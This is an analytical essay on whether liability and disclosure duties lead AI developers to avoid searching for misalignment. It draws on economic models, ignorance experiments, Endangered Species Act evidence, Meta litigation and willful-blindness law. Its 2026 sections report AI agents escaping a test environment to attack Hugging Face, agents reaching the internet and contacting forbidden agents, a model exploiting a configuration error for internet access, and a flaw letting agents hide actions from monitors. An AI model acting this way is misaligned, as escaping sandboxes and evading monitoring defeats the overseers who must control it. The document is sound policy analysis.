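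A developer can even design a system to leave less evidence. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) formally models a vendor that chooses how easy its AI system is to audit. Harm is more likely to leave evidence a regulator can act on if the system is easy to audit, so the vendor can lower its expected penalties by making audits harder. In the model, customers see how auditable the system is before they adopt it and can refuse it, but customers have no such view of a developer's interpretability work.

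Customers must also care about the flaw. If most of the harm falls on other people, buyers might value a flawed product at 92 instead of 20. Every gain from testing in the example is then a tenth as large. Even with fully suspicious buyers, a seller would pay no more than 7.2 for a test, so no seller would run one that cost 10, whether or not the law required disclosure. This case fits concealed goals better than it fits faults that spoil a model's everyday work. A model that the developer uses only internally has no customers to draw conclusions from the developer's silence.

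Many customers wouldn't understand the findings. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) cites American federal home loans, where 50 different disclosure forms overwhelm borrowers and do not curb predatory lending. It recommends writing AI disclosures for journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can explain them to the public. Their explanations could make customers more suspicious of a developer that discloses nothing. They would also make a published finding more damaging to the developer, which gives developers with a duty to disclose a reason not to look for misalignment.

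### Tests that find little

The economic models assume that a test reveals the truth, but an interpretability search may not. Suppose a test in the example catches only 60% of flaws. A product that passes is then worth about 96.6, because some flawed products pass too. If buyers cannot see how thorough the test was, a seller can run one that catches 5% of flaws and describe it in the same terms. Its product will almost always pass, so under mandatory disclosure the seller would get about 96.2 on average, compared with 92 if it ran the 60% test or no test at all. Buyers would eventually learn to distrust such results, and then an honest seller could not profit from a thorough test either. A duty to publish findings can therefore encourage developers to search less thoroughly as well as less often.

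*Test Design*, an economic model in which sellers choose both the test and what to disclose, predicts that simple pass/fail certificates will dominate the market. In the model, a planner could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. AI developers also have considerable freedom to choose their tests and what to disclose. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which cites research by Singh and colleagues, Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models, before it released Llama 4. Those tests measured the variants' performance, but a developer looking for a reassuring misalignment result could similarly try many probes and prompts in private.

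A duty to publish every result would make selective reporting harder, but only if somebody could check that nothing had been left out. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of the documents AI vendors offer to government buyers, concludes that voluntary self-reports can look like disclosure without giving buyers a way to verify them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends pairing publication requirements with independent verification of safety claims. Even an honest result can mislead by chance. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) points out that a model that fails on one sample of evidence may pass on another, which gives a developer an excuse to repeat a test that went badly.

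### Publishing findings without having to search

A duty to publish is likely to discourage searching most among the developers who are most likely to find a problem. Suppose half the sellers in the example privately know that their products have a 2% chance of a flaw, and the other half know that theirs have an 18% chance. A test costs 5, and sellers must publish the result. The safer half will test, because their products then sell for 98.4 on average. Buyers infer that silent sellers belong to the riskier half and pay them 85.6. The riskier sellers would get the same amount on average if they tested, so they save the 5 and don't test. As a result, nine in ten of the flawed products go untested. Without the duty, the riskier sellers would test too, since they could publish good results and keep quiet about bad ones.

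Repealing a disclosure duty would do less good for AI than the example suggests. Customers can't see a developer's search for misalignment and may not care about misalignment, so they put little pressure on the developer to prove anything. The developer might search more without the duty, but outsiders would then depend on it to act on bad findings it didn't have to share. These predictions all come from theory, so the size of either effect at a real company is unknown.

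Developers could instead publish what they searched for as well as what they found. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes that they disclose whether and how they have stress-tested their safeguards, including how much effort they put into getting around them. It predicts that developers will be somewhat reluctant to reveal tests that show weak safeguards. A similar disclosure for misalignment would cover the methods, the model versions and the time spent. This would make it harder to pass off a shallow search as a thorough one, but it would not by itself make searching worthwhile, because buyers in the example already know that a silent seller under the law has not tested, and they still pay it 92.

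Polinsky and Shavell observed that mandatory disclosure would be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate the search, because firms could no longer avoid findings by not looking. They doubted that regulators know enough to do this. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one, and do not require tests of how long the brake cables last. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) reached a similar conclusion for AI in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, using a formal model of algorithms that may harm outsiders. In their model, mandatory testing alone did not produce the best outcome for society. Combining it with liability for the harm came close if tests were cheap, but a thorough interpretability search is not cheap.

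## What shows that people and firms avoid costly knowledge?

The calculations so far concern people who avoid information because it would cost them money. Laboratory experiments test whether people also avoid information when only their own conscience would make them give up money.

### A choice between five and six dollars

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) paired participants anonymously and let one member of each pair choose between two payments. Option A paid the chooser $6 and option B paid $5. In the first version, choosers could see that A paid the other person $1 and B paid them $5, and 74% chose B.

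In the second version, the computer screen hid the other person's payments. These were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped between the two options, in which case the option that paid the chooser more was also better for the other person. Choosers could reveal the payments for free by clicking a button. Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, a review of this experiment and its successors, that 44% didn't click. When the payments were the same as in the first version, only 37% chose the generous option.

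Someone who doesn't click to see the other person's payoffs has a defensible reason to take the extra dollar, because the other person gets $3 on average from either option. A developer under actual-information negligence is in a similar position, since it can reasonably release a model it hasn't examined.

The expected-cost calculation does not predict this behaviour, since these choosers could have clicked the button and still taken the $6. Many preferred not to know, apparently because knowing would have made them feel obliged to give up the dollar. If people at AI developers react the same way, even a promise that the company could break without penalty might discourage them from looking for misalignment. Concern for safety would not always prevent this, because it is people who care about a harm who have guilt to avoid.

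The result might have another explanation, since clicking takes effort and delays payment, and people tend to judge a harmful action more harshly than a harmful failure to act. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore had choosers open one of two folders, only one of which revealed the other person's payments. Opening either folder took the same effort, and the researchers could not tell who had chosen which. Even so, 53% opened the folder that kept them ignorant. Only 27 of the 54 students were choosers, so each percentage is based on only a few people, but chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop in generosity.

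*Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu, Ivan Soraperra, Margarita Leib, Joël van der Weele and Shaul Shalvi, covers 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, all in variations of the same experiment.

| | Chose not to know | Generous when told | Generous when they had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana and colleagues | 44% | 74% | 37% |
| Larson and Capra | 53% | 78% | 22% |
| *Ignorance by Choice* | 40% | 55% | 39% |

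The pooled drop in generosity, 15.6 percentage points, is less than half the drop in the original experiment. The share of people who chose ignorance ranged from 16% to 73%, with a median of 44%, in the 14 studies for which Grossman and Hua had figures. They also list experiments that found no effect, including some with Norwegian participants.

### Excuses and inattention

Some people who don't click may not be paying attention. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Vu and Leib report that people who chose to look were seven percentage points more likely to be generous than people who received the information without asking. If participants had skipped the button only through confusion or laziness, the two groups should have been equally generous. Vu and Leib concluded that at least some people avoided the information to protect their self-image, though they could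 not rule out that others failed to click by accident.

The seven-point gap doesn't show how many of the 40% were making excuses and how many weren't paying attention. It is also weaker evidence of excuses than Vu and Leib suggest. Someone who intends to take the $6 regardless has no use for the information and may skip the button out of indifference. That would make the people who look more generous on average, even if nobody is making excuses. In the original experiment the gap was only one point, with 75% of those who looked and found conflicting payments being generous, compared with 74% of those who had been told.

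Other experiments in Grossman and Hua's review are more convincing on this point. In some, participants remained ignorant even when it cost them money, which laziness would not explain. In others, people who would by default have stayed ignorant readily sought the information once ignorance no longer excused a selfish choice. But Grossman and Hua also suggest that inattention, limited memory and short-sighted reasoning may explain a sizable part of this ignorance.

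Whether people stay ignorant also depends on the default. In a 2014 experiment by Grossman, ignorance was most common when participants had to act to get the information, less common when they had to choose one way or the other, and rarest when they had to act to avoid it. At an AI developer, somebody normally has to approve an interpretability project before it can begin, so ignorance is the default.

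Conditions in a company are very different from those in these experiments, however. The participants, many of them students, risked a dollar and acted alone. In a company, the manager who refuses to fund a study may never meet the researcher who wanted to run it, and neither may feel responsible for the result. Large sums, lawyers and the fear of public blame could strengthen the motive to avoid knowledge. Bartling, Engl and Weber, whose work the review cites, found that ignorance can protect people from being blamed by others as well as from blaming themselves. But a company also employs people whose job is to find problems, and colleagues can object when a manager avoids looking. The experiments make it believable that people tend towards strategic ignorance, but the 40% is not an estimate of how many developers would avoid evidence of misalignment.

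### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

The American Endangered Species Act works somewhat like a misalignment trigger. Landowners may not damage the habitat of a protected species that lives in their trees, but they may log identical land where the species is absent. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines, which are also valuable timber. Federal guidelines from 1985 required private owners to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony. Setting aside 200 acres cost an owner between $30,000 and $200,000 in lost timber sales, and the law provided no compensation.

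Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction Under the Endangered Species Act*, tested whether owners cut their trees early to keep woodpeckers away. They used 1984 and 1990 surveys of 1,199 forest plots in North Carolina and the locations of known colonies. Owners near many colonies were more likely to get woodpeckers, and so had more reason to cut. Lueck and Michael estimated that an owner had a 44.1% chance of cutting a 50-year-old stand with no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance with 171, after allowing for the trees' age, value and species, the type of owner and the productivity of the site. Owners near many colonies also cut their trees about three years younger than owners near few.

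Lueck and Michael thought it more likely that a few owners had changed their plans a lot than that everyone had cut slightly early. One landowner, Ben Cone, began cutting his pines when the trees were 40 years old instead of 80.

Lueck and Michael estimated that early cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of habitat, enough for 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. The lowest estimate uses only colonies within five miles, and at that distance the effect was not statistically significant. Woodpeckers also don't settle at random, so some unmeasured feature of the areas they favour could have encouraged cutting. The law did save some habitat by restraining owners who already had birds, but Lueck and Michael could not tell whether this outweighed the habitat lost to early cutting.

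A separate study supports the main result. In *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting*, Zhang found that owners near known or suspected woodpecker habitat were especially likely to cut their timber, and to clear-cut it.

The government later made the duty cheaper. In 1992 it drafted rules that roughly halved the acreage required for each colony, and in 1995 it began promising owners who protected their existing birds no further restrictions if more arrived. Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in data from the 1990s. That fits the expected-cost calculation, which predicts less early cutting when the cost of the obligation, *K*, falls, although other things may have changed in the same years.

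Some owners still had a strong enough incentive to cut down their trees. *Woodpecker Massacre* (2006), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, described landowners in Boiling Spring Lakes, North Carolina, who felled mature pines after the federal wildlife agency told them it was mapping possible woodpecker habitat. The mapping prompted them to destroy that possible habitat because they feared that building restrictions would sharply reduce the value of their land.

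These landowners prevented the fact that would have triggered the duty, which isn't strictly the same as avoiding knowledge of it. A developer that declines to examine its model leaves any misalignment in place. A developer that made its models harder to examine would be a closer match to the landowners. The woodpecker studies are good evidence that a costly duty can change behaviour before it applies, but they don't show how often people would simply refuse to look. Refusing costs less than felling a forest, and it leaves no physical evidence for researchers to measure.

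### Meta's research on young users

Most of what outsiders know about research that companies prevented or limited comes from lawsuits and former employees. The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging violations of consumer protection law. Meta handed over four documents containing messages between its researchers from November 2022 to July 2023, along with other documents. It then demanded the four back, claiming attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between a client and its lawyers confidential. The District alleged that Meta's lawyers had blocked research and told researchers to alter it in order to obstruct investigations.

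Judge Yvonne Williams ruled against Meta on October 23, 2025. Her order in the D.C. Superior Court's *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes what the messages contained:

- In two documents, researchers passed on lawyers' advice to remove parts of research showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it.
- A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits.
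- The fourth recounted legal advice about a presentation on teenagers' exposure to harmful content, which researchers had planned to give to executives.

The third document is the closest to strategic ignorance, while removing results that researchers already have is closer to concealment.

Williams applied the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from communications that further a crime, a fraud or comparable misconduct. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice that furthered such misconduct. Probable cause is a low standard, and she said she was not deciding whether Meta had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling but did not dispute the content of the messages. According to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*, the company replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed." Even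 if that is true, it doesn't answer the allegation that lawyers stopped some research from producing findings.

Other courts have not settled the matter. In January 2026, a federal judge in California held that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, 2026, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals refused to overturn Williams's decision. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had filed a brief urging the court to reverse her, the court held that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", a test that a ruling can pass even if it is wrong.

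In the wider litigation, a former Meta researcher says that the company's in-house lawyers interfered with his work. In August 2026 a federal judge refused to let Meta broadly block his testimony on privilege grounds but questioned whether his work was relevant to the case, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026). Unsealed court documents also concern an internal experiment from 2020 that Meta allegedly halted. After Babel's *Meta's Legal Team Abandoned Its Ethical Duties*, an opinion piece by critics of the company, cites the experiment to accuse Meta's lawyers of burying research. If Meta stopped the study because it disliked the early results, it treated them much as the manager in the hypothetical treated a suspicious signal, but stopping because the method was poor would have been an ordinary research decision. An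 outsider would need the researchers' reasons from the time to know why the study was stopped.

On August 26, 2026, during a trial over claims that Meta had hidden harms to young people, a federal judge approved a $17.1 billion settlement between the company and 29 states, as Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported. The settlement shows that a company in Meta's position could have had billions of dollars at stake in what its researchers wrote down. It is not a finding that lawyers limited research, and the total doesn't show how much the internal documents added to it. The dispute over attorney-client privilege continued in September, when a federal judge ordered Meta to review its claims on 300 documents again, according to Atkins (2026), in *Meta Flaunts 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*.

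Cases like this cannot show how common the practice is. The four documents came to light because researchers put the advice in writing, Meta handed the messages over and the District noticed them. If the lawyers and researchers had only talked, there might have been nothing to find. A company that, unlike Meta, never paid for research on teenagers would have had no such messages to hand over.

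## Are AI developers avoiding evidence of misalignment?

Ramakrishnan predicts that lawsuits will discourage AI developers from investigating risks, because victims can use a company's own research against it in court. A victim has to show that the product caused the injury, and the company's tests may prove this. The tests may also show that the company knew of the danger, which exposes it to punitive damages, an extra sum awarded to punish a defendant. A company that has already found something worrying therefore has a reason not to study it further. The manager in the hypothetical had a similar reason to stop, although he feared a delay rather than a lawsuit.

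Lawsuits over toxic substances have long discouraged companies from looking for evidence of harm, but Ramakrishnan thinks the problem may be worse in AI. One reason he gives is that makers of chemicals, cars and consumer goods answer to agencies that can require tests, order recalls or restrict sales, which gives them a reason to look that AI developers lack. He may overstate this contrast, since he also cites California and New York statutes that require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols. His other reason is that society relies on the developers themselves, because the leading experts and technology are concentrated in a few companies.

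He thinks it would be unwise to treat AI developers as far more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products, though he doesn't assume they care only about money.

### Is a thorough search a good defence?

But a developer can present its search to the jury as proof of reasonable care, as Ramakrishnan accepts. Elsewhere in his article, he explains that under a negligence rule, a company's chief lawyer can tell its executives that testing as well as the best of their competitors will give them some protection against ruinous damages.

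Developers already cite their safety testing as a legal defence. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had encouraged him. The estate claimed that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week and that its chief executive had overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, that the model had passed and that it had published the scores. Both sides evidently expected a jury to care how thoroughly OpenAI had tested the model, so testing too little carries its own legal risk.

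A hypothetical example helps compare that risk with the danger of creating evidence. Suppose a model may already have caused $1 billion of harm. Victims have a 50% chance of proving this if the developer investigates, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. Under negligence, they must also persuade a jury that the developer was careless, and they have a 50% chance of doing so without an investigation.

| | Expected damages without an investigation | Expected damages with one |
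|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $100 million | $500 million |
| Negligence, if the investigation doesn't affect the jury's view of the developer's care | $50 million | $250 million |
| Negligence, if it lowers the chance of a careless verdict to 30% | $50 million | $150 million |
| Negligence, if it reveals earlier warnings and raises that chance to 90% | $50 million | $450 million |

Diligence is worth $100 million to the developer in the third row, but investigating still leaves it $100 million worse off. It would gain only if the investigation cut its chance of being found careless to below 10%. The example leaves out later accidents that the investigation might prevent, and a developer that expected many of these could still gain by investigating.

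### Why strict liability would not be a cure

In Shavell's analysis, strict liability leads firms to gather the right amount of information because they pay for all the harm they cause. In practice, firms pay only for harm that victims can trace to them. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes evidence about causation more dangerous to a company, because the victim no longer has to prove carelessness as well. In the example, investigating costs the developer $400 million under strict liability and $200 million under ordinary negligence.

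The same problem can affect how a developer releases a model. If the developer publishes the weights and a criminal uses the model in a cyberattack, the victims will struggle to prove which model the criminal used. They may be able to prove it from the developer's logs if the developer keeps the weights and sells access instead. Either liability rule therefore rewards publishing the weights, which is the riskier choice. Under negligence, however, the developer must also consider that a jury might find that choice careless.

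Even under strict liability, evidence that a company knew of a risk can lead to punitive damages, and it may persuade a jury to award more for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish both kinds of damages, but Ramakrishnan objects that compensation for measurable losses alone is often too small to make companies careful.

He also points out that strict liability works badly when the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Either disaster would bankrupt it, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release, or to pay for research that would show which release is more dangerous. A negligence rule gives it some reason to do both, because a jury might find a developer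 not liable if it took more care.

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to investigate, but he doubts that any change to liability would be enough and wants the law to require investigation in advance. His case against strict liability is strongest for harm that is hard to trace. The developer gains much less by not investigating if the model's misconduct leaves the victim with clear records, as breaking into another company's servers may.

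### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when they broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office blamed the attack on OpenAI's "choice to test models it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

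In the case, his office said OpenAI had admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Ramakrishnan's argument would lead a developer to fear having its own admissions used this way. But Bonta's office also alleged that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, so the state blames the company for what it failed to notice as well as for what it knew.

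OpenAI's spokesperson responded by telling reporters that the company had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. No court has tested the allegations. If California wins because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, other developers' lawyers may advise them to learn less about their own models, but if it wins because OpenAI missed the signs, those developers will have a reason to monitor their models more closely.

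### What developers search for and what they report

Anthropic's alignment assessments, the parts of its system cards that deal with misalignment, combine behavioural tests with interpretability. In 2026 the company reported two unflattering results: that of its experiment on test recognition in Claude Opus 4.6, and the evidence that Claude Mythos 5 was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive.

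OpenAI's leaders put more weight on monitorability, or how well people can follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI's reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In a statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the research leaders cited their published tests of monitorability and the system card for GPT-6 Astra as signs of how much they invest in it. A chain of thought is much easier to read than a list of activations, but it is useful only while the model keeps writing down its reasoning.

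These publications report findings and methods, but they are a poor guide to how hard developers looked for misalignment. A published result may come from a week's work or a year's, and readers can't tell how many suspicious signals the researchers left unexplained.

Redwood Research and METR found several new vulnerabilities when they reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, so a clean monitoring record from before the review would have proved less than it seemed to. OpenAI said it had repaired every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but Redwood and METR had not verified the repairs. The findings are not evidence that OpenAI had chosen to leave the flaws in place.

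### Pauses and a cancelled release

Some of OpenAI's findings did interrupt its training. In August 2026 it paused work on training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). In September it stopped training its most capable models again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on October 1, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

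OpenAI's tests during the second pause are better evidence against avoidance than the pause itself. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws, reached the live internet and discovered ways to communicate with agents they should not have been able to contact. Each discovery gave OpenAI more to repair before it could restart training. OpenAI also published the results, and a company that wanted to know as little as possible would be unlikely to run such tests and publish what they found.

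The July attack is weaker evidence, because OpenAI could not have kept it quiet. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack by the time OpenAI traced it to its own agents on July 20, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident and press coverage in Fortune. The flaws OpenAI found in September were also fairly easy to fix, since it could repair them and resume training within 11 days, whereas a concealed goal might have no known repair. In the earlier calculation, *K* was small and the loss from another public escape would have been large, so even a selfish developer had good reason to look.

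OpenAI also decided for itself when the pause would end. On October 29, twenty House Democrats wrote to the company asking it to continue the pause until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They described the pause as still in force, although OpenAI had said on October 23 that training had resumed. If lawmakers could extend a developer's short voluntary pause indefinitely, the response would be safer, but the developer would have far more to lose from its next finding.

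The decision to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a developer accepting a large loss because of alignment tests. But the public, lawmakers and California's investigators were already watching OpenAI when it made the decision. Another incident would have harmed the company much more than usual, so self-interest explains the decision as well as a sincere concern for safety does. The decision shows that OpenAI looked for some kinds of misalignment and acted on what it found, but not how deeply it looked for kinds that users would not notice.

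The public evidence is also biased, because developers that search for misalignment and publish what they find look worse than those that search less. Treating unfavourable findings as a sign of bad safety work would give developers more reason to avoid looking.

### Weakening the promise instead of the search

A developer that finds its obligations too burdensome can change them rather than avoid evidence of misalignment. Anthropic changed its own in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, dropped the pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Semafor reported the change in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

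The calculation predicts this when competition makes a delay more damaging. The earlier promise was voluntary, so Anthropic could change it by publishing a new document. The change was public and critics could object to it, whereas a decision to give an interpretability team half the computing power it asked for would have left no public record.

The weaker promise may even make Anthropic more willing to look for misalignment, because it has less reason to fear a finding that would once have forced it to pause, though it is also less likely to pause. The change is only indirect evidence about misalignment triggers, because companies built policies of this kind mainly around capabilities. But it shows that a developer known for publishing unfavourable findings was unwilling to stay bound to a pause while its rivals went ahead.

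### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Individual employees do the searching for evidence of misalignment, and they have their own incentives. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates OpenAI's dismissal of Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang to October 1, 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on that case.

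The dispute grew out of an argument about keeping models' reasoning visible. Over the summer, some workers at AI companies discussed new designs that could reason for longer while writing down fewer steps. Balesni and others at OpenAI proposed that companies agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Balesni shared a version without company secrets with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss the subject. In September a news site claimed that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the reporting "confused", and the company began looking for the source of the leak.

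Investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. A week later OpenAI fired all three.

OpenAI said the fired employees had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and denied that raising safety concerns played any part in the firings. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI did not publicly specify what they had done (Associated Press, 2026).

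The researchers deny ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was losing his job because of how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Wang said OpenAI cited her access to an executive's email, though she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the news site.

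Nobody outside OpenAI can currently tell which account is right, because the company has published no evidence that would let outsiders check its explanation. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs, and Anthropic also tells its staff not to share model architectures with METR. But a company that wanted to get rid of awkward researchers could give the same explanation.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks that asking an outside expert about a suspicious signal carries a 2% risk of dismissal. Asking then costs the researcher $40,000 on average, while nearly all the benefit goes to other people. The company might be willing to pay that much for the expert's opinion, but the researcher has little reason to. If the rules on outside contact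 are vague, careful employees will avoid even contact that the company would have allowed.

Korbak told reporters that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This is one side's account of private conversations, and OpenAI says it encourages such debate and that many of its researchers work with outside safety organisations. Evidence that staff raised fewer concerns or had less contact with outside evaluators after October 1 would support Korbak's account.

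Building the designs that worried the researchers would also resemble landowners felling their pines before the woodpeckers arrived, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning gives investigators less to find. But developers have a commercial reason to build such a model if it performs better, so they could lower the chance of detecting misalignment without intending to avoid evidence.

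### How to tell avoidance from weak tools or haste

The response to the best-known warning at OpenAI looks more like haste than avoidance. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives answered that OpenAI needed to test quickly to keep its releases on schedule. This account is third-hand, since Constantin takes it from the lawmakers' letter, which cites the *New York Times*.

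OpenAI later said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead. If so, better monitoring was possible within a few months, and weak tools were probably not the whole explanation. But OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like, and a known attack is easier to catch than a new one.

Haste and strategic ignorance can produce the same decision, and a company can also set a deadline so tight that nobody has time to find anything. Other observations would separate them better:

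| What an outsider could compare | Strategic ignorance | Weak tools | Haste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally expensive checks that cannot delay a release | The company still pays for them | The company still pays for them | The company cuts them too |
| Search effort after a misalignment trigger takes effect | It falls | It stays the same | It falls only near deadlines |
| Reassuring and suspicious signals | Staff drop the suspicious ones sooner | Staff follow both as far as the methods allow | Staff drop both |
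| A dropped signal after the launch | Nobody returns to it | Staff return when methods improve | Staff return when they have time |

The public evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic does not allow these comparisons. It consists of results the companies chose to publish, incidents they could not hide, and disputed accounts from people who left or complained. Anthropic's policy change could in principle serve as an experiment. If the old pledge had been limiting Anthropic's search for misalignment, the staff time and computing power the company devoted to that search should have grown faster after February 2026 than at companies whose promises stayed the same. To check this, an outsider would need monthly figures from several developers and would have to account for that summer's incidents, which gave all the developers new reasons to look.

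## When does the law treat not looking as knowing?

Many laws punish people only for what they do knowingly, so anyone who expects bad news has a reason to avoid learning it. In 1882 an American trial judge told a jury that a person may not close his eyes to every source of information and then offer his ignorance as an excuse. Courts have since developed the doctrine of willful blindness, under which they treat some people who avoided learning a fact as if they had known it.

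### Four states of mind

The table shows four states of mind, using the example of a used-car dealer who buys a stolen car.

| State of mind | What the other side must prove | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | He was aware of the fact | The seller tells him the car is stolen |
| Willful blindness | He believed the fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it | He is almost sure the car is stolen and tells his clerk not to check the registration |
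| Recklessness | He consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk | He knows that some of this seller's cars have been stolen, and takes the chance |
| Constructive knowledge (negligence) | He would have known after reasonable inquiry | He never wonders about it, though the missing papers would have alerted any careful dealer |

UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* reproduces the main definitions from a template criminal code that the American Law Institute published in 1962 for states to copy. Under the code, proof of a worse state of mind also satisfies a law that requires a lesser one, so a dealer who knew the car was stolen is guilty of an offence that requires only recklessness. Recklessness isn't enough if a law punishes only knowing purchases, and the prosecutor then has to prove at least willful blindness.

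Constructive knowledge is more common in civil law. A court treats the dealer as having known, whatever he actually thought. Under some of the negligence rules described earlier, courts similarly judge a developer by what it should have learned.

### The courier and the secret compartment

A stranger in a bar in northern Mexico offered a man named Jewell $100 to drive a car across the border. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell had noticed the compartment but testified that he did not know the marijuana was there.

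In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), the defendant's lawyers wanted the trial judge to tell the jury that it could convict only if Jewell knew he had marijuana. The judge instead told the jury that it could also convict if his ignorance came entirely from "a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth." The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction. The majority argued that deliberate ignorance is as blameworthy as knowledge, and that people ordinarily claim to know things they aren't certain of. It also worried that if only positive knowledge counted, drug traffickers would take full advantage of ignorance as a defence.

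Anthony Kennedy, then a judge on that court, dissented with three colleagues. He objected that the instruction allowed jurors to convict Jewell even if he had not thought that drugs were probably in the car, and even if he honestly believed there were none. The Ninth Circuit's later model jury instruction, *Deliberate Ignorance*, meets both objections. Under it, carelessness or foolishness is also not enough to count as knowledge.

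Kennedy's two safeguards come from section 2.02(7) of the Model Penal Code, under which a person knows a fact if he is "aware of a high probability of its existence", unless he actually believes it does not exist. The section does not mention avoidance, so someone with a strong enough suspicion counts as knowing even if he did nothing to remain ignorant. Marcus, in *Model Penal Code section 2.02(7) and willful blindness*, reports that the drafters were thinking of people who realise a fact probably exists but don't find out whether it does.

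States differ on whether to accept this rule. Justia's *Knowledge of high probability* (2025) shows that Delaware has enacted it almost word for word. Missouri based its criminal code on the model but left the rule out, so in *State v. Nations*, which Open Casebook reprints, a Missouri court read "knowingly" to mean actual knowledge. The defendant owned a club where a sixteen-year-old danced for tips, and the court's reading meant that refusing to find out the dancer's age was not the same as knowing it. A legislature that wants willful blindness to count as knowledge would be wise to say so in the statute.

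### The copied fryer

The Supreme Court set out the federal test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case. The American company Sunbeam had asked Pentalpha, a manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply deep fryers. Pentalpha bought a fryer made by the French company SEB and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could sell the design, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's. The lawyer didn't find SEB's patent and wrote a letter clearing the fryer.

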